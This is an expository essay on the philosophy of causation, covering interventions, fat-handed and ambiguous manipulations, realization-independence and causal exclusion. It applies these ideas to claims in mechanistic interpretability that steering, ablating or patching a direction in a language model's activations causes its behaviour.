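# When a learned feature is a manipulable cause of model behaviour

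## Causes, interventions and features inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. In many studies, researchers find a feature inside a language model, usually a direction in those numbers, and change it while the model is running. The model's behaviour then changes. For example, its text becomes more cheerful, or it stops refusing dangerous requests. The researchers conclude that the feature causes the behaviour.

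Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that such conclusions are full causal claims and often go beyond the evidence. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that if a feature is causal, changing it should change behaviour predictably. That seems right, but researchers reason in the opposite direction when they see behaviour change and conclude that the feature caused it. The same review warns that an edit may unintentionally activate a correlated feature. Whether the conclusion holds therefore depends on what "cause" means and on what exactly the researchers changed.

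### The interventionist account of causation

Interventionism starts from the common-sense idea that if X causes Y, then someone who could manipulate X in the right way could change Y. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "in the right way". The philosopher James Woodward, who developed one of the main versions of the account, shows why with two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.

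Low atmospheric pressure moves a barometer's needle down and also brings storms, so the needle's position predicts storms without causing them. If an experimenter moves the needle by hand on days picked by a coin toss, the correlation disappears. But if she checks the pressure each morning and pushes the needle down when it is low, storms still follow, because low pressure now leads to both her pushes and the storms.

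The other is the placebo effect. A doctor gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, and they recover faster because taking a pill raises their hopes. Choosing the patients by coin toss doesn't help here, because being given the pill affects recovery regardless of what the drug does.

An *intervention*, in the technical sense, is a manipulation without these defects. It is surgical: if Y changes at all, it changes only because X did. X then causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, given the background circumstances. Woodward spells this out as four conditions on I, the process that changes X, when the question is whether X causes Y:

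- M1: I alone fixes the value of X. Whatever normally controls X loses its hold.
- M2: I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. The placebo fails here.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who checks the pressure fails here, since the pressure prompts her push and also brings the storm.
- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

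M4 overlaps with M2 but focuses on the other causes themselves. Inside a neural network, most of the problems will come from these other causes, because a network stores many quantities in the same numbers. Philosophers call a manipulation "fat-handed" when it alters other causes along with its target.

The conditions always concern a particular pair of variables, so handing out the pill may be a good intervention for finding out whether the drug discolours urine but a bad one for finding out whether it speeds recovery. The conditions also use causal terms, so they cannot define causation from scratch, as Woodward accepts. To check them, an experimenter has to know something about how I relates to Y and to Y's other causes, but she does not need to know already whether X causes Y, which is what she wants to learn.

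On Woodward's interventionist reading, "If an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" is true only when all such interventions would be followed by y, at least within the circumstances the causal model covers. This matters when a manipulation is ambiguous, meaning that X can reach the same value in several underlying ways with different effects.

Intervening on a variable can leave an outcome unchanged even when the variable is a direct cause of it. Suppose X affects Y directly with strength a, and also through an intermediate variable Z, with strength b from X to Z and c from Z to Y. The total effect of X on Y is a + bc. If a = −bc, the two effects cancel, and no intervention on X alone will change Y. X is still a direct cause of Y, because changing X while a separate intervention holds Z fixed does change Y.

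The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a simpler notion of intervention. He describes a system by a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes. An intervention on X, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations alone. In the barometer case, a storm is more likely than usual given that the needle *is* low. But the probability of a storm given do(needle = low) is the same as the ordinary probability, because the new equation for the needle doesn't link it to the pressure.

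Woodward calls this a "setting" intervention. It involves no process I, so the question of whether a real process could make the change doesn't arise. For the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides, we can set the moon's pull to a new value on paper and compute the new tides. In practice, anything massive enough to shift the moon might well pull on the oceans directly, which would violate M2. Woodward thinks the causal claim is still true, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what a surgical change would do. But Pearl stipulates that the change is surgical, whereas an actual procedure can fail to meet M1 to M4.

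### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of d numbers for each token position, called the *activation vector* h. Each entry in the list is a neuron. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back to them. The model uses the final vectors to assign a probability to each possible next token.

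Pearl's framework fits neural networks very well. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which develops statistical tests for causal claims about networks, writes a small network as three equations: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. The network has no internal randomness, so the same input with the same edit always gives the same result. Fixing a neuron of H₂ at zero means replacing that neuron's equation with 0.

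The awkward part is that single neurons often make poor variables. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the internal units that researchers have tried to treat as causes, give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers alike. Fix that neuron at zero and it is hard to say what has been removed. Researchers have therefore turned to *directions*. A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same d-dimensional space, and its *readout* is the number

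v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d,

a weighted sum of the neurons, with weights that stay the same for every input. The hope is that the readout measures how strongly some property is present, such as positive sentiment. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find good support for the view that networks represent *some* concepts in this linear way. The stronger thesis, that they represent all concepts so, is false for at least some models.

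According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than the activation vector has dimensions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Networks can tolerate this overlap as long as few features are present at any one time. However, pushing h along one direction also shifts the readouts of the directions that overlap with it.

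As Mueller and colleagues stress, the weights in v are not part of the original network. Somebody has to find them. One method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from h, and take its weights as the direction. Another is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small two-layer network that researchers train on a large stock of activation vectors. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, the latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each latent, and tries to rebuild h by adding up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by the latent's value:

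h ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector and the a's are the latents. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents and produces a dictionary of directions, usually far more than d of them. A latent's value can differ from the readout of its direction because the encoder is nonlinear. For example, a latent can be exactly zero while v·h is positive.

The "≈" can stand for a large error. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The dictionary does not describe what the reconstructions leave out. A sparse autoencoder also learns only from recorded activations, so its directions at first only describe what the network represents. Researchers have to edit the network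 to find out whether later layers use these directions.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Three edits are most common in this literature. *Steering* adds a multiple α of a direction v to the activation vector h. *Directional ablation* subtracts h's component along v, which leaves a readout of zero. *Activation patching* replaces h with h′, the activation vector from a run on another input, or replaces only h's component along v with that of h′.

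In a two-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so the readout is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Let the other run give h′ = (5, 0), with a readout of 3.

| Edit | New activation vector | New readout | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv | v·h + α | α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), readout 5 |
| Directional ablation | h − (v·h)v | 0 | (0.8, −0.6), readout 0 |
| Patching along v | h + (v·h′ − v·h)v | v·h′ | (2.6, 1.8), readout 3 |
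| Patching the whole vector | h′ | v·h′ | (5, 0), readout 3 |

Ablation and patching set the readout regardless of what the earlier layers computed. Steering shifts the readout by α, so its final value still depends on the earlier layers. Strictly, steering therefore fails M1. This hardly matters for a single known input, because a researcher can choose α to reach any readout she likes. But if she uses the same α on a thousand prompts, the readout will differ from prompt to prompt.

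The last two rows have the same readout but quite different vectors, (2.6, 1.8) and (5, 0). The algebra does not guarantee that the later layers will treat them alike.

In an earlier version of their survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) cite an example of steering that injects a direction corresponding to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, illustrates patching with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". A researcher runs the France prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Germany prompt with one component's activations swapped for the saved ones. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries something the answer depends on. The size of the move, measured for example in the probability of "Paris", is the component's *indirect effect*.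 This is informative only if the component is a small part of the network because, as Mueller and colleagues note, swapping an entire layer gives the same output as typing in the other prompt.

Millière and Buckner illustrate ablation with grammatical number. A researcher trains a probe to tell singular from plural nouns and removes the probe's direction from the activation vectors. The probe's readout is then exactly zero, but the network may still have the noun's number available in other directions. So she trains a second probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats the process. If the model then gets worse at its task, she infers that it was using grammatical number.

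### Two senses of "feature"

In that example, people use "feature" for two different things, a direction in the activation vectors and the property of being singular or plural. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate them with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the internal item that represents something, such as a neuron or a direction. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Interpretability papers use "feature" for both, sometimes within a few lines. Joshi and colleagues count four kinds of internal item called features (neurons, directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit), and for their own purposes define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace. Under that definition, experiments must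 determine whether a feature means anything.

The distinction between vehicle and content matters because researchers can be right that a direction causes a behaviour but wrong about what it represents. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses a request because of something like a concept of toxicity or because of a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Suppose researchers label a direction "toxicity" and find that ablating it stops the refusals. The experiment is good evidence that the direction matters to refusal. But if its readout in fact tracks mentions of demographic groups, then "the model refuses because it represents the request as toxic" is false, and anyone who relies on the label will wrongly expect the direction to respond to a toxic request that mentions no group. Labels can also be nearly right. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate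 one known defect of sparse autoencoders with a latent for words beginning with "e" that does not activate on "elephant", because "elephant" has its own latent.

Conversely, in the grammatical-number case, a noun's number may well affect the verb the model picks even though the first probe's direction has no effect, because the later layers read number from somewhere else. The probe's accuracy does not show that its direction affects the output. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and others in which the ease of extracting a property with a probe did not correlate with its importance for the task.

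Millière and Buckner adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when an activation pattern represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, it influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can misrepresent by signalling the property when it is absent. Probing gives evidence only about whether the information is there. Editing the network gives evidence about whether the pattern has any influence on behaviour, provided that the edit changed what the researcher thinks it changed.

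### An exact edit and an open question

Interpretability researchers have more low-level causal knowledge of the system they study, and more control over it, than almost any other experimenters. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relations between all the components are known. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, who work on the formal theory of simplified causal models of networks, agree that in an obvious sense we already have all the low-level causal facts. Anyone with access to a model's activations can also replace h with any list of d numbers and run the remaining layers, so it is always possible to set h exactly, in Pearl's sense.

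This may be why the field has come to use "intervention" so loosely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as any modification to the model's computation graph. For Mueller and colleagues, "do" means setting a variable to a value it would not naturally have taken. Neither description includes anything like M2 or M4.

The edit qualifies as an intervention on h because the researcher's code alone sets the vector, the code directly changes nothing else that the output depends on, and comparing two runs on the same prompt keeps everything earlier in the network the same. But the published claim is usually about the readout v·h, or about positive sentiment, rather than h itself, and the edit affects the output through whatever the later layers do with the whole altered vector. The edit counts as an intervention on the named feature only if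 it affects the output through v·h and nothing else that changed with it, and if the result is the same or nearly the same for other activation vectors with the same value of v·h.

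## Two ways an intervention can fail to test its target

Philosophers and statisticians studied both halves of that requirement in work on diets and drugs, well before anyone steered a language model. A fat-handed manipulation fails the first half, and an ambiguous one fails the second. An experimenter can easily mistake one problem for the other, or have both at once, and fixing one does not fix the other.

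### Fat-handed interventions

Suppose a researcher changes X to see whether it causes Y. Her intervention is fat-handed if it also changes some other cause of Y that is not on the path from X to Y. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines credits the term to Kevin Kelly and explains it with a chess player whose fat hand knocks over other pieces while reaching for one.

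Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, give the example of a researcher who puts people on a lower-calorie diet to learn how calories affect body mass index. The diet also changes how many vitamins they get, and vitamins affect body mass index too. If the participants lose weight, she knows that the diet works, but not that the calories were responsible.

The diet breaks two of Woodward's four conditions. It breaks M2 because it affects body mass index by a route that bypasses calories, and M4 because it changes vitamin intake, which is another cause of body mass index. It can satisfy M1 if the researcher controls every meal, so that nothing else decides how many calories people eat, and M3 if she assigns the diets by coin toss, so that nothing that influences the assignment also affects body mass index. As with the placebo, random assignment doesn't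 prevent the violations of M2 and M4.

If the effects are linear, the size of the error is easy to work out. Let each unit of X change Y by a, and each unit of the other cause Z change Y by b. A diet that changes X by ΔX and Z by ΔZ changes Y by aΔX + bΔZ. If the researcher credits all of this to X, she will estimate the effect of one unit of X as

a + b(ΔZ/ΔX).

The second term is the error, and recruiting more participants doesn't shrink it. If it has the opposite sign to a and is larger in magnitude, she will get the direction of the effect wrong.

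Whether she can repair this depends on how the unwanted effect reaches Y. Scheines distinguishes a manipulation that is itself a direct cause of Y, which he calls fatal to causal inference, from one that works through a further variable Z. In the second case, she can compare people who have the same Z and see whether X still makes a difference. This requires people with the same vitamin intake but different calorie intakes, and there are none if her one diet always changes the two together. She then needs another diet with a different ratio of ΔZ to ΔX, which gives her two equations for the two unknowns a and b. Bailey and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call triangulation, in which researchers use several interventions with different likely side effects and measure and report those side effects.

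All of this assumes that the researcher has thought of the vitamins. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, conjectures that people by default treat their own voluntary actions as if they met the conditions for an intervention. This default works well for light switches but is much less safe for diets.

### Ambiguous manipulations

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, argue that how we set a variable often matters, even when we set only that variable. Accounts of intervention generally assume that it doesn't. The problem arises with variables defined in terms of other variables. If a value of the defined variable is compatible with different values of the underlying variables that are the actual causes, an instruction to set it to that value is ambiguous.

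Their example is total cholesterol, which combines HDL and LDL. In the example, HDL prevents heart disease and LDL causes it. Researchers who know only about the total recommend low-cholesterol diets, but the diets change the proportions of HDL and LDL differently, so experiments with them give conflicting results.

In the numerical version, HDL and LDL can each be low or high. HDL is high with probability .2 and LDL with probability .4, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is Low if both are low, High if both are high, and Medium otherwise.

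| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | .8 × .6 = .48 | .4 |
| High | Low | Medium | .2 × .6 = .12 | .1 |
| Low | High | Medium | .8 × .4 = .32 | .8 |
| High | High | High | .2 × .4 = .08 | .3 |

The rate of heart disease in the whole population is

.48 × .4 + .12 × .1 + .32 × .8 + .08 × .3 = .484.

Among people at Medium, the risk is (.12 × .1 + .32 × .8)/.44, or about .61. This is an average over people who reached Medium without treatment, of whom three have high HDL for every eight with high LDL. The risk may be different for people a doctor moves to Medium. Their risk will go from .48 to .1 if she makes HDL high and LDL low, or to .8 if she makes LDL high and HDL low.

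A treatment could also work differently in different patients. If it brings a fraction p of them to Medium through high HDL and the rest through high LDL, the rate of heart disease will be

.1p + .8(1 − p) = .8 − .7p,

which can be anything from .1 to .8. The treatment is better than doing nothing if p is above about .45 and worse if it is below. In either case every patient's total cholesterol is exactly what the doctor ordered.

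Setting total cholesterol to Medium could have an effect of .1 or .8, depending on how Medium is reached. Without further information, Spirtes and Scheines regard this whole range as the most informative answer. A Bayesian could instead put prior probabilities on the ways of reaching Medium and calculate a single expected rate, but that rate depends on the prior. If the two ways are equally likely, the rate is .45, slightly better than doing nothing. If they are as common as they are among untreated people, it is .61, which is clearly worse. One could also answer "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines call it misleading to give just one of the possible numbers, say .1, without indicating that there are others.

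Unfortunately, a randomised trial gives the same answer. Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to take a drug that raises HDL, and blood tests confirm that everyone who takes it ends up at Medium. The rate of heart disease is .1 in this group and .48 in the other, so the researchers conclude that medium cholesterol protects the heart. A replication with the same drug would give the same result, and a larger trial would only narrow the error bars. Another team uses a drug that raises LDL and finds, just as reliably, a rate of .8. Each team has correctly measured the effect of its drug but is wrong to report it as the effect of total cholesterol, and neither could detect this mistake from its own trial.

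*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* notes that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, and attributes it to the variable, arguing that total cholesterol is not suitable as a cause in such a study. That seems right for heart disease with these numbers, but whether a variable is suitable can depend on the effect being studied.

### When it doesn't matter how the value comes about

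Spirtes and Scheines show this with a second example that changes only the risk of heart disease, which is now .1 if both kinds of cholesterol are low, .3 if exactly one is high, and .8 if both are high. There are still two ways to set total cholesterol to Medium, but both lead to a risk of .3, so they call the effect on heart disease *determinate*.

The effect of total cholesterol on other diseases can be ambiguous. Both examples include a "Disease 1" that depends on HDL alone, with probability .9 if HDL is high and .2 if it is low. Setting total cholesterol to Medium therefore gives a .9 or a .2 chance of Disease 1, depending on whether HDL ends up high or low. So the same variable can have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another.

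A determinate effect of this sort would be quite a coincidence if nothing explained it. Standard methods for inferring causes from data assume *faithfulness*, roughly the assumption that statistical independences come from the structure of the causal graph and never from numbers that happen to match. The case a = −bc, where a direct and an indirect effect cancel exactly, violates this assumption. So does the second cholesterol example, because the two routes to Medium have to give exactly the same risk. Spirtes and Scheines therefore have to relax the assumption to allow for determinate effects at all. So we shouldn't expect a quantity defined for convenience to have determinate effects without some reason, such as a mechanism that responds only to the total.

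Observational data sometimes show signs of the problem. By the numbers above, among people at Medium in the first example, heart disease affects about 36% of those with Disease 1 and 77% of those without it. Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL and does not itself prevent heart disease, so the difference shows that people at Medium differ in ways that affect their risk of heart disease. In the second example, the rate is 30% in both groups. Researchers can make this check only if they have measured something like Disease 1, and Spirtes and Scheines had no general conditions under which the data would reveal the problem.

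### Realization-independence and independent fixability

Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* makes the absence of ambiguity a requirement on causes. It argues that a large-scale variable, such as the temperature of a gas, can be a genuine cause. Many arrangements of molecules, which Woodward calls *realizers*, give a gas the same temperature. For temperature to cause an effect Y, all or almost all realizers of a given temperature must lead to the same value of Y, or to the same probabilities for its values. This condition is called *realization-independence*.

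Pressure passes this test, to a good approximation. Describing the gas fully takes six numbers for each molecule, three for position and three for momentum, but once the temperature and volume are given, these details make practically no difference to the pressure. A variable can pass the test for one effect and fail it for another, as with cholesterol. Woodward's example is the specific heat of a gas, which one cannot explain from temperature and pressure without quantum mechanics.

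The condition also suggests an experiment, which is to hold the higher-level variable at one value, vary the lower-level variables with separate interventions, and see whether the outcome changes. In the first cholesterol example, this means keeping the total at Medium while exchanging HDL for LDL. The risk of heart disease rises from .1 to .8, and Woodward would conclude that total cholesterol does not count as a cause of heart disease, which is a stronger conclusion than reporting a range. In the second example, the risk stays at .3.

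Few real variables will meet the condition perfectly, so Woodward allows weaker versions of it. The condition might hold only for the realizers that are likely to occur, or the higher-level variable might account for most of the variation in the outcome rather than all of it. He accepts that each concession introduces some ambiguity. If hardly anyone had high HDL with low LDL, it would be nearly true that people at Medium have a .8 risk, until somebody invented a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL. Experimenters produce combinations that were rare before, so a condition restricted to common realizers may fail when they rely on it.

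Woodward's other condition, *independent fixability*, concerns which variables can stand in causal relations to each other. A set of variables satisfies it if interventions could give each variable any of its possible values whatever values the others have. A combination of values counts as possible here if logic, mathematics and the meanings of the variables allow it, even if the laws of nature would never bring it about. Saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly do not satisfy the condition, because nobody can say it loudly without saying it. So neither can cause the other, however well they correlate. The position and momentum of a particle do satisfy it, because in mechanics any position can go with any momentum, even though momentum is mass times the rate of change of position.

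Total cholesterol and heart disease are independently fixable, but total cholesterol, HDL and LDL are not, since the total can't be low while HDL is high. Nobody can change the total while holding both of its components fixed, so on a literal reading of M4, it would follow that no one can ever intervene on the total. In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel apply this argument to higher-level phenomena in general.

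Woodward's main example of a higher-level variable that meets both conditions is the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. The voltage affects how easily current flows through the membrane's ion channels, and these currents in turn change the voltage. To separate the two effects, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp, a device that held the voltage at a chosen level regardless of what the channels were doing. Experimenters can also alter the channels separately, by molecular means. Experiments have therefore shown directly that the voltage and the behaviour of the channels are independently fixable. In Hodgkin and Huxley's model, the exact arrangement of charges along the membrane doesn't matter to the channels once the overall voltage is given.

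Even so, Woodward doubts that these conditions are enough. A variable might meet them and still be a scattered combination of small-scale quantities that no ordinary large-scale procedure could measure or change. He would also like to require some kind of coherence, like that of a gas when a heat bath affects all its molecules in a coordinated way, but says he doesn't know how to state this precisely.

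### Having one problem without the other

Suppose a drug sets total cholesterol to Medium and also lowers blood pressure, which halves the risk of heart disease whatever the patient's cholesterol. We can pair each of the two cholesterol examples with either this drug or one without the side effect. The four resulting cases cover every combination of the two problems.

| | Drug changes only cholesterol | Drug also lowers blood pressure |
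|---|---|---|
| First example (untreated rate .48) | .1 or .8: ambiguous | .05 or .4: ambiguous and fat-handed |
| Second example (untreated rate .24) | .3: neither | .15: fat-handed |

In the second example, medium cholesterol raises the risk from .24 to .3, but a trial of the fat-handed drug would show the risk falling to .15. If the researchers measure blood pressure and compare patients who have the same blood pressure, they will recover the right answer, .3.

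In the first example, the same correction only changes .05 or .4 back to .1 or .8, because the ambiguity has nothing to do with blood pressure. Removing the ambiguity would require specifying how the drug should produce the total, which would turn the question into one about HDL and LDL. The .4 is the most alarming number in the table because a drug that raises LDL puts every patient in the most dangerous cholesterol state, yet would still do better in a trial than no treatment, thanks to its effect on blood pressure.

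### Psychological interventions

Psychologists, like interpretability researchers, want to know what a particular internal state does, but they can rarely change one mental state alone. *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (Eronen, 2018) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and *soft*. A soft intervention shifts a variable without taking full control of it, so it fails M1, as steering does. Eronen finds no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions with both defects. He adds that psychologists can realistically hold other causes fixed only for groups, and that findings about groups don't justify conclusions about individuals. Interpretability researchers are better off in this respect because they can run the same prompt with and without the intervention.

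Bailey and colleagues discuss the effect of happiness on health, which has both problems in the table. Several things can make people happier, such as a self-help workshop or exercise, and the resulting happiness may affect health differently in each case, which would make "raise happiness" an ambiguous instruction. Each method is probably also fat-handed. A workshop might also motivate people to look after their health, and it is hard to see how anyone could raise happiness without improving mood.

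Researchers disagree about what to conclude when there is no single obvious way to manipulate a variable. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argue that studies of obesity and mortality lack a clear causal meaning unless they specify how people's body mass index would change, since different methods could have different consequences. Judea Pearl disputes this on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, which discusses a proposal to blame lifestyle or soda consumption instead of obesity. Bailey and colleagues describe the same disagreement about happiness. One school holds that the effect of happiness on health is not a well-defined question, while the other holds that it is, though the method of raising happiness may still influence what happiness does. On either view, a researcher who finds that a workshop improved health can't conclude from that alone that happiness improves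 health.

A perfectly surgical intervention on the mind may also be the wrong experiment. Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, wants interventionism to cover cases in which a person's reasons cause what she does. But M1 puts the experimenter in sole control of the variable, and a belief or an intention is normally controlled largely by the person's other reasons. Campbell therefore holds that a surgical intervention on a psychological state would suspend the person's rational control over it. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, reports that Campbell also thinks the interventionist account needs amending for psychology. An experimenter who avoids the fat hand by implanting a belief directly may learn only what an implanted belief does, which could differ from what the same belief does when the person has arrived at it herself.

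Some psychological labels may not pick out a single state. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) discusses "impaired concentration", a symptom that patients report in several mental disorders. It may mean that the mind goes blank, intrusive thoughts keep interrupting, or the person drifts off topic. Eronen thinks these are separate properties with different causes and effects that look alike only on the surface, rather than different realizers of one property. If so, a treatment for "impaired concentration" could change any of them, and a questionnaire that adds them up would not show which one had changed.

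Triangulation helps somewhat in the happiness case. If workshops, exercise and other methods all improve health by about as much as we'd expect from how much happier they make people, that is evidence against both problems, because the methods probably differ in both their side effects and the kind of happiness they produce. If the results disagree, we can't tell from that alone whether the side effects or the kinds of happiness are responsible. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods are less varied. If every known way of making people happier also lifts their mood, the results could agree perfectly even if better mood caused all of the improvement in health.

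## Can a quantity computed from other quantities be a cause?

A researcher computes a readout from the activation vector, much as a doctor computes total cholesterol from HDL and LDL. Philosophers say that the readout *supervenes* on the vector, meaning it cannot change unless the vector does. The neurons also cause the model's output, so M4, read literally, would rule out any intervention on a readout, just as it would for total cholesterol, and no readout could then be a cause.

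The candidate cause is the readout v·h, not the direction v. Woodward holds that only variables can be causes, and that a variable must be able to take several values. The direction is a fixed list of weights, so "the refusal direction causes refusal" has to be shorthand for a claim about the readout.

### The exclusion argument

Philosophers know this problem from the debate about how a decision can move an arm. Many hold that mental states supervene on brain states without being identical to them. Jaegwon Kim argued that mental states would then have no causal role. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, the arm's movement already has one in the brain, so the decision contributes nothing unless such events routinely have two sufficient causes.

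Some philosophers, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, thought interventionism would answer Kim's argument, because it lets us find out by experiment what mental states cause. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, replies that Woodward's original definitions lead to Kim's conclusion by themselves, and from weaker assumptions than Kim's. Let M be the decision, P the brain state it supervenes on, and E the movement.

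1. M causes E only if an intervention on M with respect to E is possible.
2. Such an intervention must be independent of every cause of E that is not on a path through M.
3. M supervenes on P. The two are distinct, and neither causes the other.
4. P causes E.
5. So P affects E by a route that bypasses M (from 3 and 4), and an intervention on M would have to be independent of P (from 2).
6. But every change in M comes with a change in P (from 3).
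7. So no intervention on M with respect to E is possible, and M does not cause E.

Leaving P out of the causal model doesn't help. An intervention has to be independent of all of E's other causes, including any the model omits. Otherwise the experimenter who checks the pressure before pushing the barometer's needle could make her push count as a proper intervention by leaving the pressure out of the model, and the needle would then count as a cause of storms. Baumgartner makes this point with a similar abstract example in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*.

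Baumgartner doesn't believe the conclusion. He thinks scientists should find out whether decisions cause movements, and that no definition should settle it in advance. He therefore takes the argument to count against one of its premises, either Woodward's definition or the claim that M is distinct from P.

If M is the readout, P is the activation vector and E is the probability of a refusal, the argument would show that no direction's readout affects refusal, whatever the experimental results.

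### Woodward's reply

Woodward's position has changed over time. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, distinguishes four readings of Woodward's definition of a cause. On the reading he thinks Woodward intended in 2003, "M causes E" is false, because nobody can intervene on M in the required way. On the reading Woodward suggested in 2008, the same impossibility makes the claim meaningless. A loose reading makes the claim true, but it also implies that every variable causes itself.

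*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) argues that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what an experimenter should hold fixed. We normally hold other causes fixed because they could mislead us about the one we are testing. But someone testing whether a drug cures a disease doesn't try to hold the drug's chemistry fixed while varying whether patients take it, and nobody would test the effect of total cholesterol while holding HDL and LDL fixed. Such experiments are impossible, but that has no bearing on whether the drug works.

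The revised definition, as Baumgartner reconstructs it, adds exemptions to the old one:

- An intervention on X may affect Y through X or through anything that X is related to by supervenience or definition.
- It must still be independent of Y's other causes, except those on these permitted routes.
- In testing whether X directly causes Y, the experimenter holds other variables fixed, but not those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition.

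Setting total cholesterol now counts as an intervention even though it changes HDL or LDL. The drug that also lowers blood pressure is still fat-handed, because blood pressure is not part of the definition of total cholesterol.

Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, reaches a similar result with a different argument. He allows two variables in the same causal model only if experimenters could in principle set them independently, and he thinks only such variables can confound each other. P therefore never appears in a model with M, and an intervention on M doesn't have to be independent of P.

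The exemption is rather broad when X is a readout, because the quantities that define it can include every neuron in the layer. If v = (0.6, 0.8) as before, then the vector w = (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to v.

| | Activation vector | v·h | w·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Patching along v | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | 1 |
| Patching the whole vector | (5, 0) | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the later layers respond only to w·h. Patching along v then has no effect, as it should. Patching the whole vector changes the output and also raises v·h from 2 to 3. Read literally, the revised definition counts this as an intervention on v·h, because the change reaches the output through the two neurons that define v·h. A researcher who stopped there would attribute to v·h an effect that w·h caused.

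She could reply that she should have held w·h fixed, because it is a separate variable that can take any value regardless of v·h. That seems right, but she can only hold it fixed if she knows about w.

She can test for realization-independence without knowing w. The last two vectors have the same v·h but lead to different outputs, so v·h fails the test in this network. On Woodward's view, then, a readout can be a cause, but only if all or nearly all activation vectors with the same readout have the same effect. Even then, Woodward claims only that we *may* explain the outcome by the higher-level variable, because doing so leaves out nothing that makes a difference to the outcome. An explanation in terms of neurons, if someone could give one, would not be inferior.

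### An idle variable that no experiment can expose

Baumgartner replies that the revised definition allows higher-level causes but leaves no way to find evidence for them. Suppose an experimenter changes M, and E changes too. Perhaps M and P both affect E, or perhaps only P does. The only way to distinguish these hypotheses would be to change M while holding P fixed, which is impossible because M supervenes on P.

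Under the revised definition, M nevertheless always counts as a cause. Baumgartner considers two readings of this. It could be a claim that idle variables of this kind don't exist, but he sees no argument for that. Or it could be a convention for drawing causal diagrams, but a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would be just as legitimate, and M would then always count as idle.

Woodward answers that the two hypotheses describe the same causal structure. If no possible manipulation distinguishes them, an interventionist should say that they do not differ causally. This position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the experimental refutation of Kim that Shapiro and Sober wanted.

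Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, strengthen the exclusion argument and then propose a way to avoid its conclusion. They use only sets of variables that experimenters could fix independently, so a mental property M and its physical base P never appear together, but they still derive a contradiction. Anything that changes M must also change P, so it affects the effect E by two routes, and no one can intervene on M alone.

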